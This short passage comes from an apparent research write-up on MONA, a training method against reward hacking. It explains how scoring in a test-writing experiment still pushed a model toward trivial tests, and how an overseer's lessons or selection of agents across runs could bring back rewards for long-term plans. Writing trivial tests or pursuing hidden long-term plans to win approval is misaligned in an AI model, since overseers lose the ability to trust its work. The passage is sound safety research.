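The test-writing experiment had an omission of this kind, since the scores ignored how well the tests covered the problem. MONA prevented the model from choosing trivial tests to make the coding step easier. Some pressure towards simple tests may have remained, because a valid test with a wrong expected answer scored 0.3 instead of 1. If the model gets the answer to a difficult test right 70 per cent of the time, that test scores 0.79 on average, while a trivial test scores nearly 1. This pressure evidently didn't spoil the results, but it might have with more training.

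The overseer can learn from mistakes between training runs. After the complaints about outdated prices, the overseer would approve only of copies that expire quickly. Such lessons indirectly bring real outcomes back into training, but no action receives credit for its own consequences. If a developer repeats the process many times and keeps the agents with the best later results, this selection could again reward long-term plans, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.
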